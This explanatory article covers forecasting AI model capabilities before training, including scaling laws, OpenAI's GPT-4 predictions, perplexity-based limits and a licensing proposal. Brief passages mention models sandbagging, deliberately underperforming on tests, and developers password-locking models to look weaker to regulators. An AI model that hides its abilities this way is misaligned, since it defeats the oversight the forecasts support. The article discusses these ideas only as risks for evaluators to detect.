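# Forecasting an AI model's capabilities before training, and deciding when a result counts as a surprise

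## What a forecast made before training is for

Capability forecasting means trying to predict, before training an AI model, how well it will do on tests. Some researchers and companies have proposed that developers record these predictions and treat a large forecasting error as a reason to examine the model more closely, even if it has crossed none of the danger thresholds the developer set in advance.

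Forecasting before training responds to the way developers build large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose a training method, a body of text and an amount of computing, rather than programming each ability, and find out afterwards what the model can do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, calling the prediction of a model's abilities before training "a fun guessing game".

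### Testing against a list

Developers look for danger with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, break the usual procedure into four steps. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause serious harm. For each one, they design safe proxy tasks that require the same skills, then try their best to get the model to complete them. If it succeeds, the developer takes an action it chose in advance, such as holding back the release.

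Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives a worked example for cyberattacks. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous fifteen years, asked specialists what each stage had cost the attackers, and estimated how far AI might cut those costs. It then tested Gemini 3 Pro on two groups of hacking challenges at the level of an experienced professional. The model solved 11 of the 12 challenges in one group, but none of the 13 in the other from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had met an "alert threshold", which is set below the critical level to give early warning, but had not reached the critical level, and judged it fit for release. That verdict did not depend on whether the model had solved more challenges than Google's engineers expected.

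These tests can miss abilities that nobody foresaw. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the policy behind the tests, derives its critical levels from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, so an unforeseen ability has no critical level, proxy task or alert threshold. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a language model that has also learned from genetic data and so notices a biological threat that human specialists have missed. Evaluators who never thought of the threat will not have written a test for it.

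*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" and notes that users keep finding abilities that developers did not anticipate. One early discovery was that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at many problems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise notes that unexpected capabilities often become apparent only after a developer has built and released a system.

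Thresholds also depend on forecasts already, though less visibly. Google's alert thresholds are meant to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. To set them, Google has to guess how far models will advance between assessments, and its framework allows for more frequent testing if progress uses up the safety buffer. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers cannot robustly justify this guess, because nobody has a method for predicting the size of the gap between a warning sign and the dangerous ability, or whether a gap exists at all.

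### An expected score as the baseline

Before training, the developer commits to an expected score on each of several tests, with a range around it. After training, it runs the tests under the conditions it described and compares the results with the forecast. A score outside the range starts a review, which can begin by checking ordinary explanations: test questions that leaked into the training text, a bug in the grading, or better prompts than the forecaster assumed. If none of these explains the score, the developer understands the model less well than it thought and has good reason to test it more widely.

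Forecasts of this kind usually start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 operations as a threshold for models that might lie beyond anything trained by 2023. 25,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations per second, would take about 46 days to reach that total.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's error or score as a function of training compute, model size or data. The simplest form is a power law,

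error = a × C^(−b),

where C is training compute and a and b are constants that the forecaster fits to smaller models. Suppose that b is 0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the error by about 29 percent. If a trial model with 10^24 operations gets 84 percent of a test wrong, and one with 10^25 gets 60 percent wrong, the formula gives about 42 percent for a model with 10^26. The expected score is 58. These figures are invented, and real test scores are often less obliging. Anderljung and colleagues observe that a model's overall error on its training objective tends to fall smoothly as compute grows, while particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved quite suddenly.

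The score also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers spend on getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools or extra training. Barnett and Thiergart describe a software security test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5 percent of one common type of memory flaw. A team called Project Naptime gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. A forecast is therefore of little use unless it specifies the tools and the number of attempts, since the same model could score 5 percent or 100 percent. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found provisions on elicitation in seven developers' policies.

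A registered forecast is a quantified prediction, with its uncertainty, that the forecaster records before the result can be known. An example is "The next model will score 58 on this test, with these tools and one attempt per question, and we give 90 percent odds to a score between 53 and 63." "The next model will be much better at mathematics" does not qualify, because it is not quantified. The range from 53 to 63 is a prediction interval, the range in which a new result should fall with a stated probability. It has to be wider than the uncertainty in the fitted curve alone, because the new model's score will also scatter around the curve.

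Suppose two models both score 60. The first model's developer had forecast 58 plus or minus 5, so the result is ordinary. The second model's developer had forecast 35 plus or minus 8. That result is 25 points above the forecast, about three times the margin allowed, so something about the model or its training differed from what the developer believed. A fixed threshold for review cannot separate the two cases, because it would flag both models if set at 50 and neither if set at 70.

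A forecast also helps developers notice when a score is suspiciously low. If the developer expected 58 and the model scores 30, the result looks reassuring next to a threshold of 50, but the gap from the forecast is a reason to doubt it. The testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, as in the GPT-4 Turbo case, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

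Developers can only forecast scores on tests that exist, so a model could score within every forecast interval and still have an ability that nobody listed. Forecasts can help indirectly, though. Developers list threats with a certain kind of model in mind, and a model that beats its forecasts on broad tests of reasoning or programming differs somewhat from that kind, so they need to review the list. How much this helps depends on whether unlisted abilities tend to accompany surprising scores on ordinary tests, which is plausible but can't be established from the forecast.

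Google already uses a related trigger. It compares a later version's performance on general benchmarks with that of the last fully assessed version, and a material increase can lead to a new full assessment. But the comparison doesn't involve a forecast, so an expected gain counts the same as an unexpected one of the same size.

### Why the forecast has to come first

Medicine and psychology adopted registration because researchers who choose what to report after seeing the data can mistake chance for a real effect. A drug trial may record many outcomes, such as blood pressure, heart attacks and days in hospital. If the drug is useless and the trial measures twenty independent outcomes, the chance that at least one passes a significance test at the 5 percent level is about 64 percent. Trial registries therefore have researchers file their main outcome before the results come in. In the 2010s,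 after a series of well-known findings failed to replicate, many psychologists also began to file their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

A developer with a fresh test score faces the same temptation. A team that privately expected 35 and got 60 can easily remember that the training data had improved, that the new tools were good, and that 60 had always been likely. This can happen without any dishonesty. The team can also choose, after seeing the result, which tests to compare, how many attempts to allow and which version of the model to count. So the registered document has to fix the test, the elicitation and the scoring rule as well as the expected score, and it needs a date that outsiders can verify.

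Researchers can revise a registered forecast as long as they date the revision and make it before seeing the outcomes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) provides an example from the related problem of predicting how a model will behave in public use. The team filed predictions about OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. The team then improved its method and filed new predictions on April 20, keeping the hypotheses, scoring rule and statistical tests unchanged. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. The second set of predictions came after the release, and the team reports it as blind to the outcomes but not made entirely in advance.

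In AI policy, "registration" can also mean a request for permission. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk laboratories register their research plans with an authority that screens them for forbidden work, and cites the US Food and Drug Administration's review of clinical trials as a precedent. Registering a forecast does not require anyone's approval, although *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, would combine forecasting with permission by requiring estimates of a model's capabilities before a regulator authorizes its training.

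### Where the expected score comes from

The cases from 2022 to 2026 use three baselines, and a result that is surprising against one may not be against the others.

A developer can forecast the result of a single planned training run from its compute, data and method, as OpenAI did when it registered predictions for GPT-4. A wrong forecast is informative because the forecaster knew what went into the model. But the forecaster must keep track of everything that changes between the small trial models and the large one. Barnett and Thiergart list architecture, data quality and new algorithms as well as compute. For the most part, only the developer has that information.

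To extrapolate a trend by date, a forecaster plots the best scores of past models against their release dates, fits a line, and extends it to, say, next spring. Outsiders can do this with public data, and the baseline in Anthropic's policy is also a trend. But the line shows only the usual pace of progress. If a company uses ten times the usual compute and gets a correspondingly strong model, the score will be far above the trend, even though the company's own engineers may have predicted it exactly.

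Trends also change. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Its analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on this index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. Measured against a line fitted to earlier models, one new leading model after another would have counted as a surprise. Refitting the line to later models makes the faster pace normal, so new models stop counting as surprises even though they are improving as quickly as before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a similar effect when companies measure a new model's risk against whatever is already on the market, because a baseline that keeps moving can hide a steady rise in total risk.

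An expert can consider things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a rumor about a new training method or a hunch that a benchmark is easier than it looks. But expert forecasts in this field have a mixed record at best. Anderljung and colleagues note that DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models beat forecasters' predictions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and that GPT-4 then scored well above the forecasts too. Expert judgment is also hard to audit. Others can rerun a fitted formula that fails and look for the faulty input, but an expert who misses by 20 points may not know why.

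### Whose surprise it is

In the example of the two models with a score of 60, the second result may be surprising either because the model is strange or, just as plausibly, because the forecast was poor. A developer that forecasts poorly will repeatedly review models that a competent forecaster would have found ordinary, and after several false alarms its staff will stop taking the reviews seriously.

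A forecast can also be too vague to be useful. On a test scored from 0 to 100, a forecast of 50 plus or minus 50 can never be wrong. If each surprise delays a release, the developer has a strong incentive to give intervals that wide, so the grading has to take width into account. Among forecasters whose 90 percent intervals contain about nine results in ten, the one with the narrower intervals knows more.

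*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studies abilities that appear abruptly during training. To make a prediction that can be graded, it says, a forecaster must commit in advance to when the ability will appear, attach calibrated uncertainty, measure the false-alarm rate on runs where the ability never appears, and freeze the system before testing it blind. The paper does not count indicators as forecasts without these steps. The researchers created runs where the ability never appears by removing data or changing the model's design so that it could not acquire the ability. Their system raised no alarm in any of the 18 blocked runs, which is a good result but still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15 percent.

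Large commercial models provide few test cases for forecasts. A company trains a handful a year, changes its methods between them, and gets one result for each. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that capability forecasts lacked the track record that might justify confidence in them, and that there might be too few generations of models left before the dangerous ones to build one.

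## GPT-4: OpenAI's registered predictions and an outsider's forecast

The best-known attempt to start a track record for capability forecasts came a year before Barnett and Thiergart wrote that such forecasts lacked one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model in March 2023, compares predictions the company had made about GPT-4 with the results.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance because the model was too expensive to tune the usual way, by training it repeatedly and adjusting after each run. Instead, the company developed training methods that behaved the same way at every model size, tuned them on small models, and tested whether the small models predicted the large one's performance. It kept GPT-4's size, data and training compute secret, and its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders can't reproduce the fitted curves.

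### Predicting the loss

The simplest prediction was of GPT-4's loss, the quantity that training reduces. A language model learns by guessing the next token (a word or a piece of one), giving every candidate a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over all the tokens in the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and raising that probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.11.

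OpenAI used a power law with an added constant,

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is training compute and b is negative, so that the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

The constant c makes a large difference over long extrapolations. With invented values of a = 0.3, b = −0.15 and c = 0.6, and GPT-4's compute counted as 1, a model with 1/100,000 of the compute has a loss of 2.29, a model with 1/10,000 has 1.79, and the full-size model has 0.90. A forecaster who left out c and fitted a plain power law to the two small models would predict 0.68 for the full-size model.

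OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained by the same method with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began and used no partial results from the run. It tested the models on code from its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss fell on the curve. OpenAI describes the accuracy as high but gives neither a figure for the error nor an interval around the curve, so readers have to judge the fit from the chart.

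### Predicting pass rates on programming problems

A loss on one company's codebase means little to most people, so OpenAI also tried to predict a score that is easier to interpret. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems in Python, each with automatic tests. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI found that, on average, pass rates roughly followed

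−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = αC^(−k),

where E_P is the average over a set P of problems, and α and k are positive constants. Because the formula averages logarithms, a rise from 1 to 2 percent on one problem counts as much as a rise from 40 to 80 percent on another.

Suppose a model with 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute has a typical pass rate of 10 percent, which makes the left side 2.30. If k is 0.2, a thousandfold increase in compute divides the left side by about 4, to 0.58, which corresponds to a pass rate of 56 percent. The pass rate would be 44 percent if k were 0.15 and 66 percent if k were 0.25. These numbers are also invented, but they show how much the forecast depends on k, which is estimated entirely from much weaker models. OpenAI's fit used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute.

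OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. But the technical report doesn't cite a public registry, and outsiders saw the predictions and the results at the same time, so they have to trust OpenAI about the date.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six difficulty buckets based on how well smaller models did on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest bucket, the only one OpenAI plots. Predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the prediction on the easiest bucket, and OpenAI does not explain why.

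OpenAI restricted the formula to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, because very low pass rates are hard to measure. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, testers need several hundred thousand attempts to estimate the rate, and a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI suspected that the same law holds for the excluded problems, but it couldn't check.

This is a serious restriction for anyone who wants forecasts for safety. The method predicts how far an ability will grow once small models show a trace of it. A developer worried about a new ability wants to know about the problems on which small models never succeed, and those are the ones the method excludes. (Whether such abilities are really absent, or only hidden by all-or-nothing scoring, is a separate dispute.)

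OpenAI also published no forecast for most of the results it reported. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10 percent. The report does not show whether OpenAI's engineers expected a jump of that size.

### A trend that reversed

OpenAI does include one example of a capability that remained hard to predict, a task called Hindsight Neglect from the Inverse Scaling Prize. The prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Hindsight Neglect describes a bet and its outcome, then asks whether the person was right to take it. Suppose someone accepts a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $5, and wins. The decision was still bad, because the bet loses $89.50 on average, but a model that bases its answer on the outcome may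 call it good.

Accuracy on this task had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster with only the smaller models' scores would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would score even lower. Testing more small models of the same kind would not have helped, because they too would have been on the falling part of the curve.

OpenAI wrote that accurately predicting future capabilities matters for safety. It planned to refine its methods and register predictions "across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped others would do the same. No such predictions for a later OpenAI model have turned up. In March 2026 a team filed predictions about the behavior of GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that model already existed.

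### A forecast from outside

In February 2023, about a month before GPT-4's release, Stephen McAleese published a forecast of the model based on public information. OpenAI had finished training it the previous August, so he was predicting a result that already existed but he couldn't know. He graded his predictions after the release.

McAleese had to guess the inputs that OpenAI already knew. He assumed GPT-4 would be text-only, with about as many parameters as GPT-3, and estimated its training compute at 5.63 × 10^24 operations. He used published scaling laws to calculate a loss of 1.87. He then fitted a straight line to earlier models' losses and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and used it to predict a score of 79.4 percent. The record at the time was 75.2 percent.

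GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent and also accepted images. Epoch AI later estimated that its training took about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly four times McAleese's estimate.

McAleese's forecast did beat the simple prediction that GPT-4 would match the record. It missed by 7.0 points and the simple prediction would have missed by 11.2, so his chain of estimates removed a bit more than a third of the error.

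It's hard to tell which step of the forecast failed. More compute lowers the loss, so the fourfold underestimate of compute pushed the forecast down, but the line relating loss to MMLU may also have been wrong. When McAleese used that line to work backwards from the real score, he got a loss of about 1.85. By his own fit, a difference of about 1 percent in the loss separated a score of 79.4 from one of 86.4, so a forecaster can predict loss very well and still miss badly on an exam. Forecasters can make such a miss easier to diagnose by registering the formula along with the number. Anyone who later learns the true compute can then put it into the formula and see how much of the error remains.

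### How large was the miss?

McAleese called his prediction fairly accurate. He first calculated an error of 8.7 percent by comparing the predicted and actual ratios of GPT-4's score to GPT-3's. After a commenter objected, he instead divided the 7.0-point gap between the predicted and actual scores by the actual score of 86.4, which gave an error of 8.1 percent.

The commenter wanted to judge the forecast by the number of wrong answers. McAleese had predicted that GPT-4 would get 20.6 percent of the questions wrong, and it got 13.6 percent wrong, so he had predicted about 50 percent more errors than the model made. The commenter thought McAleese deserved some credit, but that "fairly accurate" was too generous for a forecast so near the top of the scale, where scores have little room to rise.

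Another commenter suggested a log-odds scale. If a model gets a share p of questions right, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). GPT-4's score of 86.4 percent gives 1.85 and the forecast of 79.4 percent gives 1.35, so the forecast was 0.50 too low. (The 1.85 matches the loss above only by coincidence.) GPT-4's odds of answering a question correctly were therefore about 1.65 times as high as the forecast implied.

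The discussion also included a hypothetical example, with a forecast of 91 percent and a result of 99 percent, that shows how much the scales can differ.

| Scale | Forecast 79.4, result 86.4 | Forecast 91, result 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Gap as a share of the actual score | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Errors predicted, per error made | 1.5 | 9 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.50 | 2.28 |

The two misses are identical on McAleese's measure. He replied to the second case that a student with 91 and a student with 99 both get an A. That is a fair answer if the score is a school grade, but a poor one if each wrong answer has consequences for someone. The commenter responded that if one flight in 100 crashed, rather than one in 10 million, there would be dozens of crashes an hour.

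None of these scales is correct for every purpose. Log-odds give more sensible intervals near the top of a test. A margin of 0.5 in log-odds around a forecast of 97 percent runs from 95.1 to 98.2 percent, while a margin of 5 percentage points would extend past 100. But log-odds magnify trivial differences near the top. On a test with 1,000 questions, going from 995 right answers to 997 is a change of 0.51, slightly more than McAleese's miss. Log-odds also don't account for guessing, which scores 25 percent on a four-option exam such as MMLU.

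The choice of scale matters once a company attaches consequences to a missed forecast. Suppose a developer had registered 79.4 percent for GPT-4 and promised a review if the result missed by more than 10 percent. The miss is 8.1 percent of the score, so there would be no review. But the model made 34 percent fewer mistakes than forecast, and by that measure a review would be required. Staff who want to ship the model could sincerely defend the first measure once they knew the result. Even McAleese, who had no product to ship, settled on his measure after he knew the score. The developer has to choose both the scale and the denominator when it registers the forecast, because the same gap in mistakes is 34 percent of the number predicted and 51 percent of the number made.

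### Loss as a limit on training

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, which is calculated from loss. Developers would promise not to exceed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had better ways to understand and monitor what their models do. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) argued more generally for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

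Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token is the same as in a choice between two equally likely options. Perplexity rises and falls with the loss, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. The limit is a floor because better models have lower values.

OpenAI published loss figures for its models along with the proposal. According to Faisal's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (2026), the loss is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, about 2.5 and less than about 2.2. The test text is again OpenAI's internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

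Such figures are easy to misread without knowing the unit and the text they were measured on. When McAleese graded his forecast, he read GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code as about 1.2 bits per word and converted it to 1.73 in natural-logarithm units, which he called much lower than his forecast of 1.87. He had divided by 0.69 instead of multiplying, and the correct figure is 0.83. Even that is not comparable with his forecast, which came from scaling laws for general text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, warns that scores also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and this makes comparisons between companies harder.

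More basically, loss does not show what a model can do. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion of that model at OpenAI, quotes a speaker who says the company can predict the loss, but that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". Mowshowitz quotes a harsher remark from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. That is a little unfair to the 2023 forecasts, since OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rates on easy and moderately hard programming problems, and McAleese came within 7 points on MMLU. But it is true of the abilities that worry people. Pachocki connects the models below 0.8 with expert-level hacking and new mathematics only after the fact.

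Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But Kaplan objected to basing a limit on loss, because it doesn't account for the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as they want.

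This matters much more than it did in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining and that the model did about equally well on multiple-choice questions before and after the later stage. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, gives Kaplan's figures for more recent models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A registered forecast of loss has the same problem, because a developer could have predicted o1's loss correctly and recorded a success without learning about the 15-point rise in capability.

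*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov fitted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on Epoch AI's capabilities index to the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (range 35 to 75 percent) continued without any change in perplexity. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly, because a limit would push companies to put more effort into everything except pretraining.

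Kaplan also objects that companies could easily evade the limit by changing training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, but it could be excellent at everything else. Much smaller distortions would also work. If a trivial formatting token makes up 1 percent of the test text, and the developer trains the model to give it a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.4, the loss rises by 0.083, about as much as the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

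A registered forecast would offer some protection here. If the developer fits its scaling law to honestly trained small models, a large model with an artificially high loss will land above the curve, and the developer will have to explain why. But a developer determined to cheat can distort the small models in the same way, and the curve will then predict the false loss.

Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to make reinforcement learning more attractive, since companies would shift effort to it from pretraining. He thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards, and according to 凤凰网 the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would still track loss, but he would also measure the finished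 model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

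## A proposal to make forecasts a condition of training

OpenAI chose which GPT-4 predictions to make and publish, and it would have faced no penalty for getting them wrong. *Certified Safe*, published in August 2024, proposes a licensing scheme in which a developer would have to predict a large model's test scores before it could legally begin training. A regulator would compare the predictions with the actual scores during training and could stop the run.

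The scheme is modeled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on a list of requirements, the manufacturer shows through tests that the aircraft meets them, and the FAA then approves the design. *Certified Safe* describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration that would do the same for AI models. The agency would also require approval before training, partly because thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists.

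### What a developer would have to predict

The rules would cover models whose developers plan to use more than 10^26 operations, counting all stages of training. The regulator could also include some smaller models with unusual designs. The threshold comes from a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. No known model had passed the threshold when the report appeared.

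In its application, the developer would describe the model's design and data, the compute for each stage of training, the safety measures and the security of the data centers. It would also estimate the model's capabilities at several checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that it saves during training and can test like a finished one. For each checkpoint, it would predict benchmark scores, give a tolerance range and justify both with data.

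In one method, much like McAleese's for GPT-4, the developer predicts the loss at each checkpoint and then predicts the benchmark scores from the loss. But according to the report, this method may not reveal abilities that emerge suddenly.

Forecasting a model's capabilities at several checkpoints gives several results per training run, while forecasting only the finished model gives one. But these results are not independent. If the developer has misjudged the quality of its data, the forecast for every checkpoint will be off in the same direction, so five misses in one run may reflect a single mistake.

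The regulator would also use the predictions to decide how well the developer must protect the model. The safety measures would include a buffer to handle a model somewhat more capable than expected. The developer could train the model only at a site secure enough for its predicted capabilities, since a more capable model attracts more determined thieves. If the regulator could not verify the arguments behind the estimates, it would probably refuse the application.

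### When scores fall outside the range

The developer would test each checkpoint, using extra training where necessary to bring out the model's abilities. If a score fell outside the forecast range, the developer would have to revise its predictions for the rest of the run before continuing.

When an early checkpoint misses its forecast, the developer may not be able to tell how to revise the later forecasts. Suppose a developer predicts scores of 40, 50 and 58 after one third of training, after two thirds and at the end, each plus or minus 5, and the first checkpoint scores 52. If the model stays 12 points ahead of the forecast, it will score 62 at the second checkpoint and 70 at the end. If it stays 30 percent ahead, it will score 65 and then about 75. The 3-point gap at the second checkpoint is smaller than the tolerance the developer asked for, so the developer may not know which curve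 the model is on until training is almost over.

*Certified Safe* would not require the developer to explain the surprise. It argues that a developer who understood the extra capability would probably have predicted it, and that large models are hard to explain. The regulator could regain confidence if the revised predictions came true, or if the developer argued convincingly that the new abilities were harmless. Checking the revised predictions is a weak test, because almost anyone can extend the curve from the early scores, and a correct extension shows that progress is smooth but not why it was faster than expected.

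If the revised predictions were well above the original ones, the developer would have to strengthen safety and security for the run and its data centers. In extreme cases, the regulator's board could force a pause. The report's example is a model that reaches the state of the art only a third of the way through training and is likely to improve much further. The board could also order a pause if it would probably have rejected an application that included the new predictions.

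A developer may be able to predict that a model will reach the state of the art that early. Suppose the best existing model used 10^26 operations and the new run will use 10^27. After a third of the run, the new model will have used more than three times as much compute as the existing one, so it should be at least as good. A developer that had predicted this would already have the stronger security in place. Otherwise, it would be training a much more valuable model than its data center was meant to protect.

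Apart from revising the forecast, these measures apply only when a model scores too high. If a model scored far below its forecast range, the developer would only lower its later estimates. To catch sandbagging or poor elicitation, a regulator would have to investigate scores both above and below the range.

### Would developers make honest forecasts?

*Certified Safe* argues that developers would have good reason to predict accurately. Developers who overestimated a model's capabilities would pay for security they did not need, while those who underestimated them would risk a pause or closer scrutiny. Both incentives are real, but the argument works only if the regulator handles the tolerance range properly.

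If the regulator bases its security requirements on the middle of the range, a developer can predict 50, plus or minus 30, and pay for the security of a model that scores 50, with no risk of a pause until the score passes 80. The regulator could reject the application for such a wide range. But the report says that wide ranges may be acceptable for particularly novel models, provided the developer narrows them during training. This gives developers a reason to describe their models as novel. The FAA, by contrast, adds requirements for novel designs. It added 32 special conditions to the requirements for the Airbus A380, largely because the existing rules did not cover some of the plane's features.

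The incentive improves if security requirements depend on the top of the range. Suppose each extra point at the top costs the developer $1 million in security, and a pause costs $100 million. If the developer's forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, its cheapest choice is to set the top about 10 points above its best guess. This leaves a 2 percent risk of a pause, and the extra security and that risk together cost about $12 million on average. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the best margin is about 17 points and the average cost is about $21 million. The developer would still ask for a wide range, but halving its forecast errors would save it about $9 million.

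Real costs would not rise smoothly like these invented ones, because the scheme would certify data centers up to fixed security levels. A company that already owned a site with the highest level could raise its forecast above any plausible score at no extra cost. That would not harm security, but the forecast would no longer reveal surprises. To prevent this, the regulator would have to judge the width of the forecast range separately from the security arrangements.

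Developers may also be tempted to underpredict, because they save money on security as soon as training starts, while the pause comes later and may not come at all. They might expect the regulator to hesitate before stopping a run that had already cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The report counters that large developers need a new approval every year or two, so a bad reputation with the regulator could leave them behind their competitors. It acknowledges that this may not deter a company that believes enormously valuable AI is close.

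### Who could check

The developer would run the checkpoint tests itself, and it could keep a score inside the predicted range by testing badly. GPT-4 Turbo's results on memory flaws depended heavily on its tools, so a developer that had predicted a low score there could just choose worse tools. This might not be deliberate, because staff have little reason to try harder once the score is within the range.

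*Certified Safe* considers the risk of outright fraud. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators learned the truth when an employee defied his supervisors and told them. Developers could similarly "password-lock" a model so that it performs like a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. To catch this, the regulator could repeat a random or secret sample of tests, build up private tests, inspect sites and protect whistleblowers. The report still rates fraudulent results as a problem of uncertain severity, and secret use of an unapproved model as a severe one.

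To check the forecasts themselves, the regulator would need people with a different skill, who could judge whether a scaling law fitted to small models justified a prediction for a large one. Only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates work in government, according to a survey the report cites, while the FAA's certification service has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors and other specialists. The report suggests that outside consultants could fill the gap, and it expects few projects at any one time. Unlike any single company, the regulator would see every company's predictions and results, so after a few runs it could compare a new forecast with the past errors of similar ones.

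The proposal would not cover every capable model, however. The report cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. On that trend, a developer could match a model from August 2024 trained with 10^26 operations by using about 9 × 10^24 operations in December 2026, and would not need to file a forecast. Lowering the threshold would bring in many more companies, and the report offers no settled solution.

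### Forecasting from weaker models

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, had earlier proposed a simpler kind of forecast. The team included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Before a large training run, a developer would test its previous models and the small experimental ones leading up to the run, and use their results to forecast the large model's results. It would also look for unwanted tendencies that grow with scale, and repeat the tests for extreme risks at regular intervals during training.

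In this design, the developer delays the run if the small models suggest that the large one will be dangerous, even if it is confident in its forecast. *Certified Safe* would instead catch a developer that had predicted a harmless model and got a dangerous one. A sensible policy needs both checks, because an accurate forecast of a dangerous ability is no reason to go ahead.

Shevlane and colleagues did not attach tolerance ranges or penalties to the forecasts. They suggested that an outside auditor or regulator might eventually have to approve risky runs, but left the details open.

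### A quiz for developers

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed prediction evaluations, in which a developer has to predict test results it has not seen. The test does not depend on trusting the developer's account of when it made its predictions.

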